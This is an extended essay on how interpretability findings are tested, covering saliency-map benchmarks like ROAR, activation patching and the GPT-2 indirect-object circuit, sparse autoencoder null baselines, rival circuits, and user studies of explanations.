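Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore often neighbours, which tend to share a topic. In a different dataset, another cluster of neighbours lies furthest in that direction. But the researchers also found some directions with a more general meaning. For 1.9% of pairings between a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. Chance alone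 would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, and in almost none across four.

The illusion can arise without cherry-picking, because a fixed rule selects the top ten sentences and an author could report them honestly. The check that exposed the problem was easy to run, since it needed only more text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers routinely use several datasets.

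### Venues built around figures

Distill, the online journal that published *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, gave figures an unusually large role. Its reviewers judged whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, communicated outstandingly well and showed scientific integrity. They filled in a worksheet with 11 scores from 1 to 5, five on communication and five on correctness and honesty. Two scores were for diagrams. Another was for how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results, and the worksheet listed interactive diagrams and open code as things that would help. Reviewers could praise a conjecture as long as the authors presented it as one. None of the questions was about how the authors had chosen their examples.

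An interactive figure can partly make up for that, because readers can choose examples themselves, though many may not. Distill (2018) counted more than 6,000 readers who had opened the notebooks attached to its articles, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles. The notebooks let readers rerun and change the experiments. Distill also published the reviews of accepted articles, let readers raise problems afterwards, and showed significant unresolved ones in the margin.

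The journal Distill took a lot of work to run. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers, and its volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a hiatus, which later became indefinite. The editors were burned out. They had been coaching authors and then having to accept or reject their papers, and critics saw the editors' own articles as a kind of corruption. They had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose, which was to get unusual formats recognised as real publications. They concluded that liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones had not changed their minds. They doubted that ordinary peer review catches many errors, and thought reviewers' effort would do more good if it went to important and controversial papers.

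Distill's closure shows that it is hard for volunteers to keep up careful editing of elaborate visual articles. We can infer little from it about whether Distill's standards were right, because none of the reasons for closing was that figures had turned out to be bad evidence.

Some of the same people went on to publish on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where the AI company Anthropic has published its interpretability research since 2021. According to the site, they publish there because Distill is on hiatus. The site hosts long interactive articles alongside much rougher notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. No outside editor can reject an article, so readers have to scrutinize it themselves, as conference reviewers would have done before publication.

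Anthropic itself invited some of this scrutiny for a 2022 article on superposition, the way networks seem to pack several concepts into one neuron. Its researchers asked for comments from outsiders with whom they had discussed early results, and published them below the article. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported that they had reproduced central plots. The Redwood group also found that one set of diagrams looked quite different when they changed the networks' activation function, and the DeepMind commenter solved a small case exactly and found a kind of solution that Anthropic's researchers had missed.

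This is better than conference review in one respect, because hardly any conference reviewers rerun the experiments. But the authors picked the commentators, nobody could reject the article, and the networks were small enough to retrain cheaply. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments in an article about the internals of Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, because they don't have its weights, but they can try the method on other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have published replications and extensions of the Thread's work on tracing circuits. Because the group includes Anthropic's own researchers, its work is more a collaboration than an independent check.

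### From a picture to a finding

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, also from the Thread, Olah and Jermyn (2024) give the best defence of this way of working. They argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers. Measurements can decide between hypotheses people already have. But a physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the sun shines could have measured for years without considering nuclear reactions, because nobody had thought of them. Likewise, someone had to see cells under a microscope before anyone could count them.

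They are especially critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it represents some interesting property, and then measure it carefully. Such a metric can be measured precisely and still track something else. They give an example from their own team, which was testing a change to how it extracts features from a network. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers did not discover that they were misleading until they read through the features.

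Olah and Jermyn tell real observations from imagined ones by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise that cannot have come from the instrument or from anything else except the thing being studied. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells qualify, and would even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and left them out, because no amount of selection could produce such detail by accident. Olah and Jermyn think the weights connecting curve detectors in InceptionV1 also qualify. Some saliency maps don't, because much of their structure comes from the input photograph.

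This standard is sensible, but the hardest part of meeting it is ruling out "any other source". BERT's top sentences had plenty of structure, but it came largely from the dataset. The structure in a realistic feature visualisation may come from the second model used to keep it realistic. Researchers usually discover such sources by running a control, such as a random network, a random direction or a different dataset, so the qualitative approach needs experiments sooner than its defenders sometimes suggest. People can also agree that a network contains structure, which is what the standard tests, and still disagree about what to call it. Olah and Jermyn accept this for the curve detectors.

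*Feature Visualization* gives a small example of how a figure can lead to a testable claim. The first image the researchers generated for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once, with an added reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the researchers revised their guess to fur texture. If this was right, the neuron should also fire on things that merely look furry. The images in the dataset broadly supported this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

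The spoon is better evidence than ten more images of dogs would have been, because the two hypotheses make different predictions about it. To establish a finding, the researchers would need images from another collection, drawn at random from the neuron's whole activation range and not just the top. People who did not know the hypothesis would have to describe these images, along with sets chosen for random directions, to show how often a convincing label turns up by chance. If the "fur" label held up in these tests, it would be a finding about what makes the neuron fire. Images alone cannot show whether the classifier uses the neuron to recognise dogs. That requires changing the neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

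## Can measurements on the network itself show that an explanation is right?

Changing an activation requires access to the inside of the network. Changing the input is easier, and many tests of saliency maps do that. Suppose one map of the beagle photograph marks the ears as important and another marks the lawn. In a deletion test, a researcher paints the ears grey, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for "beagle" falls, then does the same with the lawn. The map whose pixels cause the larger fall ranks higher. The test takes little computation and doesn't depend on human opinion about what a dog looks like.

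But the classifier's training data contained no beagles with grey ears, and a network can't be expected to behave sensibly on inputs unlike its training data. The score may fall because the ears mattered, or because the network handles photographs with missing patches badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were deleted at random, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Yet new networks trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so the first network failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike its training data.

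### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark around this retraining step and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has five steps.

1. Train a classifier, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
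4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat this for other shares, from 10% to 90%, and train five networks each time because results vary between runs.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

They first tried ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell early when they removed numbers in that order without retraining the model, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy held until all 12 useless numbers were gone.

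On three large image collections, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, whatever share of the pixels they removed. (The plain gradient had passed the weight-randomisation test for saliency maps.) SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did no better. Two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, far outperformed everything else. The first squares each noisy map before averaging, and the second takes the variance of the maps instead of the average. In the example images, these two removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

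### Two pixels with the same information

Retraining deals with the strange inputs by replacing the network, which causes a different problem. For example, a dataset might be half dog pictures and half cat pictures, with two corner pixels that are both white for dogs and both black for cats. The rest of each picture is noise. A network has learned to read the left pixel and ignore the right one. Three maps give different explanations of this network.

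| The map marks | Accuracy of the original network after deletion | Accuracy of a retrained network after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The left pixel (correct) | 50% | 100% |
| The right pixel (wrong) | 100% | 100% |
| Both pixels (half wrong) | 50% | 50% |

After retraining, the correct map ties with the wrong one because the new network learns to use whichever pixel remains. The map that marks both pixels scores best, although the original network never uses one of them. The simple deletion test does better here because it tests the original network, but it can't distinguish the correct map from the one that marks both pixels.

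To account for redundancy, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing different fractions of the pixels and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy, which would show where the last copy of the information was removed. In this example, a sharp drop would show that the two pixels are redundant, but not which one the network uses.

In the reports that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer raised much the same worry. The reviewer wrote that people use saliency maps to find out how their existing model makes its decisions, whereas ROAR trains many new models. The reviewer also asked whether ROAR would penalise a map for correctly showing that a network relies on a decoy in the corner of the image, and ROAR does penalise a correct map in the two-pixel case.

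All the methods except the two winners had scored about the same, and another reviewer blamed the benchmark for failing to separate them. They wrote that the paper's significance was "severely hampered by the negative results", and that they would raise their score only if the method was improved. After a discussion they raised it anyway but kept the objection. A third reviewer, who rated the paper 7, replied that a single analysis doesn't have to find differences between all the methods it covers.

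When a benchmark gives several methods the same bad score, either the methods are equally bad or the benchmark is insensitive, and without ground truth nobody can tell which. So it was fair to ask for more analysis. But the advice to improve the metric until it separates the methods makes sense only if the methods differ. Authors who followed it could end up adjusting the metric until it gave a more publishable result.

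The same reviewer suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps over fine-grained ones, and this turned out to be right. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, took nine kinds of map, smoothed them and ran ROAR again. Smoothing uses neither the photograph nor the network, so it can't add information about the network. Formally, this is the data processing inequality:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

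Here A is the original map, Ã is the smoothed map, X is the image, and Z stands for the network and the explanation method. The inequality means that, for a given image, smoothing the map cannot add information about Z. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74.

Song and colleagues also compared two ways of deleting 90% of each bird photograph without using a network to choose what to delete. Retrained networks still reached 62% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed one random rectangle. Deleting a solid block destroys more information than deleting scattered pixels, wherever the block falls.

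This weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since part of their advantage may come from the shape of the regions they remove. It does less to defend the methods that did worse than random pixels, because randomly scattered pixels are already about as far from a solid block as a mask can get. ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's biases, favoured smoothed maps just as often. Song and colleagues don't want people to abandon either benchmark, but they recommend reporting each map's blurriness alongside its score.

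### Activation patching

If a paper makes a claim about a neuron or a circuit, deleting pixels is a very indirect way to test it. Activation patching intervenes on the component itself. The researcher runs the network on an input x and, at one component h, replaces the activation with the value that h had on a different input x′. Everything downstream then recomputes. With f as some measure of the output, the effect of h is

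Effect(h) = E[ f(x) − f(x; aₕ ← aₕ(x′)) ]

where aₕ is the activation of h, the arrow marks the replacement and E is the average over many pairs of inputs. If the effect is near zero, whatever differs between x and x′ did not reach the output through h, or something else made up for the loss.

The new value comes from a real input, so the component does produce it, which avoids the worst part of the grey-ears problem. But the network may never produce the combination of old and new values by itself.

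Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads (components that move information between words). They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be the indirect object, Mary. Their f was the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. For x′ they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the clue of a repeated name.

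"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It starts at the output and works backwards, patching only the direct path from each head to the part of the model already explained. The resulting circuit has 26 heads and works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

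When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had been doing something else or very little, took over the copying. Someone who had tested the name movers only by deleting them would have concluded that they hardly matter. (The two redundant pixels cause the same confusion at the input.)

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

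Because of such backups, Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C works normally and every other head outputs its average value over the sentences with unrelated names. M is the whole model, and K is a set of heads that the researchers remove.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone does about as well as the model: \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of 3.56 |
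| Completeness | Circuit and model stay alike after any removal: \|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)\| is small for every K within C | Small gaps for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
| Minimality | Every head v matters in some situation: \|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)\| is large for some K | Every head changes the result by at least 1% of 3.56 |

The completeness criterion detects redundancy that an explanation misses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But if the explanation includes only the first circuit, setting K to that whole circuit and removing it leaves nothing of the explanation, while the model still works using the second. The resulting large gap shows that the explanation omits the second circuit.

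Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit failed by this standard, since a gap of 3.09 is 87% of the original effect. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they proposed. A reviewer judging by faithfulness alone would have had to prefer the simpler, less complete circuit. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

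Wang and colleagues' most convincing evidence may be a prediction. If the model selects the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7% to 23%. A matching sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Still, the prediction could have failed, and the sentence about John shows that adding just any sentence doesn't cause the errors.

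### What reviewers changed, and what they couldn't have known

ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference after a critical review that mostly concerned the wording of the claims. The submitted version suggested that the circuit explained why the model outputs "Mary", but the measurements concerned only why it prefers "Mary" to "John". Explaining that preference is a smaller achievement, since the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 49%. One reviewer pressed this point until the authors clarified the definition.

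The same reviewer questioned the use of average logit differences. Suppose the model's difference is 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 1 on one and 5 on the other. The averages are identical, but the circuit is off by 2 each time. Averaging the size of the errors instead makes the indirect-object circuit look considerably worse. The plain average is defensible for explaining why the model usually succeeds, but much less so for understanding its failures.

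The program chairs accepted the paper but asked for a stronger, more critical discussion of its limitations. They also told the authors to revise the text substantially, either justifying each claim or no longer overstating it. This review was good by the standards of the official guidelines and did not require ground truth.

Reviewers could not have asked for causal scrubbing, the test that later proved most damaging, because it didn't exist yet. Redwood Research, where the authors worked, developed it partly in response to this paper. An explanation of a network implies that some inputs are interchangeable at a given component, and that some components don't matter at all. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation allows at once. If the explanation is complete, the network should still perform as well as before.

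Variengien applied it to the circuit. The first version let the MLPs (the layers between the attention layers, which the paper had not tried to explain) operate freely along the circuit's paths, and the scrubbed model kept about 50% of the logit difference. A stricter version, which preserved only direct interactions between the heads, kept 22%. Both results varied between sentences, with standard deviations of around 60 percentage points. The first version is the fairer test of what the paper claimed, but 50% is still well below 87%.

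The basic faithfulness score depends on such choices too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found this circuit's score highly sensitive to how one removes the rest of the model. For example, Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections but measured its faithfulness by removing whole heads. They had also run into the problem themselves in an early version, when they replaced activations with averages over the original sentences. Those averages still contained the information that some name was repeated, so the heads that detect repetition seemed unimportant.

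Researchers still use the three criteria. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied them to how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and added a control that Wang and colleagues didn't have, a random set of heads of about the same size. With one choice of replacement values, the random set did at least as well as the circuit, and so did keeping no heads. With better-matched values, keeping only the circuit reduced the model's margin of 0.55 on one set of labels by 0.28, while keeping only the random set reduced it by 0.65 and keeping no heads reduced it by 0.69. The circuit clearly contains something real, but without the random set, a reader would have little idea whether losing half of the margin was good or bad.

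### Controls with nothing to find

A null baseline applies this idea to a whole method. The researcher runs the method where there is nothing to discover and checks whether it still produces a finding. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had particular trouble with null baselines.

An SAE learns to rebuild the activations at one layer of a language model, which may be thousands of numbers, from a few active features out of a dictionary of tens of thousands. That is too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers give a language model texts that activate a feature and have it write a description, such as "legal terms". The model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Researchers usually report the accuracy of these predictions, called the auto-interpretability score, together with how well the SAE rebuilds the activations.

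Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for models that had learned nothing, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had never been trained. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a further control, they fed a trained model noise in place of words, with new noise each time a word appeared.

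The noise control scored close to chance, as expected. But in the larger models, SAEs on random weights got auto-interpretability scores similar to those on trained weights and reconstructed the activations about as well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which fits earlier work in which the score distinguished trained from random single-layer models.

The descriptions of the random models' features were accurate because those features tended to respond to one word or a few, which is easy to describe and test. Even random layers preserve some of the structure of their input text, just as an untrained image network still responds to the shape of a digit. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed simple. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and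 routinely including random models as a baseline. A high auto-interpretability score is good evidence that the descriptions fit the features, but it does little to show that the model learned those features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Before that, they tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time, which nobody knows for a real model. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to happen in practice, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth,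 TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features, even under favourable conditions. The exact percentages may not carry over to real networks, because the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real network.

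For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or kept close to them. They evaluated these SAEs partly with SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

| Measurement | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
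| Sparse probing (can a single feature detect a concept such as sentiment?) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (can features change one fact and leave others alone?) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came from the most successful baseline, which was only partly random. It let each feature's direction move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target completely unrelated to its starting point (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so the SAE could still learn a lot. With directions fully fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and causal editing to around 0.6, so these two measurements do detect learning when the baseline is random enough. Sparse probing hardly detects it. At one setting, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, probably because some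 of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. They suggest that anyone proposing a new type of SAE should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. Reviewers could easily ask for this, since it requires no new theory and each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

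### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Null baselines can show that a score is too easy to get, but even when an explanation beats all of them, other explanations may score equally well. One of the tiny networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits within it reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations, each with different logical steps. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network also failed to single out one explanation, because different algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention and the same algorithm matched in several places.

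In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found rival circuits in a larger network, GPT-2, for the indirect-object task. They used an automatic search for a small set of connections that can do the task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the total across both circuits, counting shared connections once. Two random sets of these sizes would share roughly 46, so the overlap is about twice that expected by chance but still tiny.

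The search then found 20 such circuits, which had less and less in common. One circuit had only three connections, and when Chen and colleagues excluded any one of them from the search, it found another circuit that worked.

They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task and that none is the true one, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. So the second circuit performs the task when the rest of the model is switched off, but it did not keep accuracy up when the rest was running. An optimiser that selects among some 32,000 connections may be assembling circuits that could perform the task rather than finding those that normally do. Either way, passing the standard tests did not identify a unique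 mechanism.

Other evidence suggests that the problem varies from case to case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which different sentence templates for the indirect-object task led to different circuits, but also a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B that is much the same in English and Spanish. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the evidence for particular circuits did not survive these changes. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they weren't just different descriptions of the same thing.

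The possibility that another circuit produces the same behaviour matters more for some claims than for others. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 helped predict which sentences would cause the model to make errors, and it would remain useful even if another circuit predicted the same errors. But an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by deleting the circuit behind it needs to know that no other circuit can produce that behaviour. A faithfulness score of 100% would not show this. The engineer would have to delete the circuit, search for another that still produces the behaviour, and repeat both steps until the search finds none.

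## What do user studies establish, and why are they rare?

A circuit can pass every test on the network without helping the person who reads about it, so finding out whether an explanation helps people requires a user study. These studies measure different things. The easiest to collect is opinion, where participants rate how clear or convincing they find an explanation. In a simulatability test, participants use explanations to work out how the model behaves, then predict its outputs. In a task study, participants use an explanation to do a job, such as pricing an apartment or looking for a trigger planted in a model, and the researcher measures how well they do it.

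An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a classifier is meant to tell dogs from cats but outputs "dog" for any photograph that shows a lawn. Three groups of people study photographs and the classifier's outputs for them, and two groups also get saliency maps. Everyone then predicts the classifier's outputs for 40 new photographs, without maps. The numbers below are invented.

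| What the group studied | Average rating of the maps (1–7) | Correct on dogs on lawns and cats on sofas (of 20) | Correct on dogs on sofas and cats on lawns (of 20) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | – | 20 | 6 | 65% |
| Answers and tidy maps that mark the animal | 6.1 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Answers and blotchy maps that mark the lawn | 3.2 | 20 | 18 | 95% |

The tidy maps are plausible, but anyone who believes them expects the classifier to name the right animal every time, and so predicts its answers less accurately than people who saw no maps. The test reveals this only because the classifier gets half of the 40 photographs wrong. If all 40 had shown dogs on lawns and cats on sofas, every group would have scored 100%.

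### Experiments from 2018 to 2023

The best-known experiments are several years old and mostly concern image classifiers and other small models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Half the inputs in this test were ones the network misclassified, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and its output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input.

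Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved students' predictions. LIME, which approximates the network around one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income task by 11.25 percentage points. A method that points to a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.53 points. A composite of four explanations got the second-highest rating on the income task (5.10 out of 7) but raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. Overall, Hase and Bansal found no sign that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

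These estimates are rough, with margins of error of mostly 8 to 12 points either way. About one of the 20 reported comparisons would look significant by chance alone. Students always saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the practice effect by giving each of their 1,150 participants only one kind of explanation. Participants studied 15 images over three sessions and predicted the classifier's answers to new images after each session. In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. By the last session, people without explanation maps correctly predicted 62.9% of its answers, and people with GradCAM maps correctly predicted 84.1%. Maps also helped with two families of leaves, raising accuracy from 78.6% to as much as 86.3%. With two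 species of fox, none of the six methods helped. Control maps, computed without the classifier, brought no real benefit in any task, so the gains weren't just due to people paying more attention when they had something extra to look at.

The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and among the most useful for leaves, so a general ranking of methods looks doubtful. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which part of the image the classifier relies on, such as the ears, but not which feature of that part matters. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

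They also found that methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps less useful. A deletion score partly measures how the network responds to damaged photographs, so this finding is not enough to conclude that faithfulness doesn't matter.

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily do better at a task when they use the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. In the main conditions, everyone saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and people either saw its formula or didn't.

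In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's outputs. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box, even though their estimates would have been more accurate if they had. Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared.

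Other experiments tested the synthetic images that feature visualisation produces. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it too. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with the baseline, ordinary photographs from the dataset. Experts did no better than lay people.

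Matching photographs with photographs may simply be easier. Supporters of feature visualisation claim its advantage is that it isolates what causes a channel to activate, whereas a photograph of a dog's face can't show whether the channel responds to the whole face or only the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They showed crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would activate the channel more. The workers were right 60% of the time without examples, about 67% with synthetic images and 66–67% with other kinds of examples.

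The largest of these experiments, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), covered nine image models and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every model where the two were compared, and larger or newer models were no easier to understand. With photographs, people were about 80% accurate when choosing between images from the two extremes of a unit's activation. Their accuracy fell sharply for less extreme images, which shows that they had learned what activates a unit most but much less about what it usually does.

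None of these experiments tests synthetic images as Olah and colleagues used them, to suggest hypotheses that they then checked in other ways.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their own answers, and recent studies test whether these explanations help users. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Participants saw a model's answer and predicted how the model would answer a modified question, for instance about a sports car. Seeing the model's explanation made their predictions more accurate. The human part of the study covered 50 questions with seven modifications each, all with explanations from GPT-4, now an old model.

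This result doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. If a model writes that cheetahs reach 110 km/h, that fact helps readers guess its next answer, whether or not the model used it to reach its first answer.

People can also prefer an explanation without gaining anything measurable from it. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 37 people read step-by-step reasoning in a format designed for users and 43 read the standard kind. The first group rated the reasoning easier to use (6.09 against 5.69) and more useful. But the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they judged the answers or how often they corrected mistakes. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit.

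Some studies still depend on ratings. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people read four kinds of reasoning and gave DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning the lowest interpretability scores. They also rated its predictability on a five-point scale. These ratings measure how predictable the reasoning seemed, not whether people could have made correct predictions.

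### How rare are user studies?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database for papers on explainable AI. They then read the papers whose title or abstract mentioned some kind of testing with people. They found 128 papers with a human evaluation, which is a majority of the papers they read but less than 1% of those the search returned.

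| Papers in the denominator | Number | Share with a human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| All papers matching the explainability keywords | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Those that also matched the terms for human testing | 253 | 51% |
| The same papers without the 16 that were off topic | 237 | 54% |

The 0.7% in the title is best read as a lower bound, because it assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything with people. The search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but left out the very common term "user study". The 54% is far too high as an estimate for the field, since the search selected papers that mentioned human testing. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine in ten such papers, the true share would be only 7%. Narrower counts are higher, with the review by Nauta and colleagues finding evaluations with users in one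 in five of 300 papers, and the more recent count at machine learning conferences coming to 11%.

Many of the 128 evaluations were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Reviewers who check only whether a paper has a user study would give these papers full credit.

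### Why researchers avoid them

Money is a smaller obstacle than one might expect when a study can use lay people. Colin and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and estimated that testing one more method would cost about $50 per task. The first apartment experiment paid 1,250 people $2.50 each, or $3,125 in total. Experts are harder to recruit, and some of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues reviewed had only two or three. Lay people can replace experts when the task is to predict which photograph activates a channel, but hardly when it is to judge whether an explanation improves a diagnosis.

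Experiments with people also usually need approval from an ethics board, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list with time and cost as things that may be beyond a machine learning researcher's resources. NeurIPS also gave authors only six days for rebuttals in 2026, which is enough to run another ablation but hardly enough to design a study, get it approved and recruit participants. A reviewer who thinks a paper needs a user study is therefore usually asking for the paper to be resubmitted.

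Reviewers may also lack the training to judge a user study. ICML's requirements for reviewers cover research experience and publications, but not experience with human participants. Someone who has only compared algorithms may miss a leading question, or distrust a sound experiment because 30 people per group seems too few. This is a guess based on ICML's rules, and nobody seems to have measured how much it matters.

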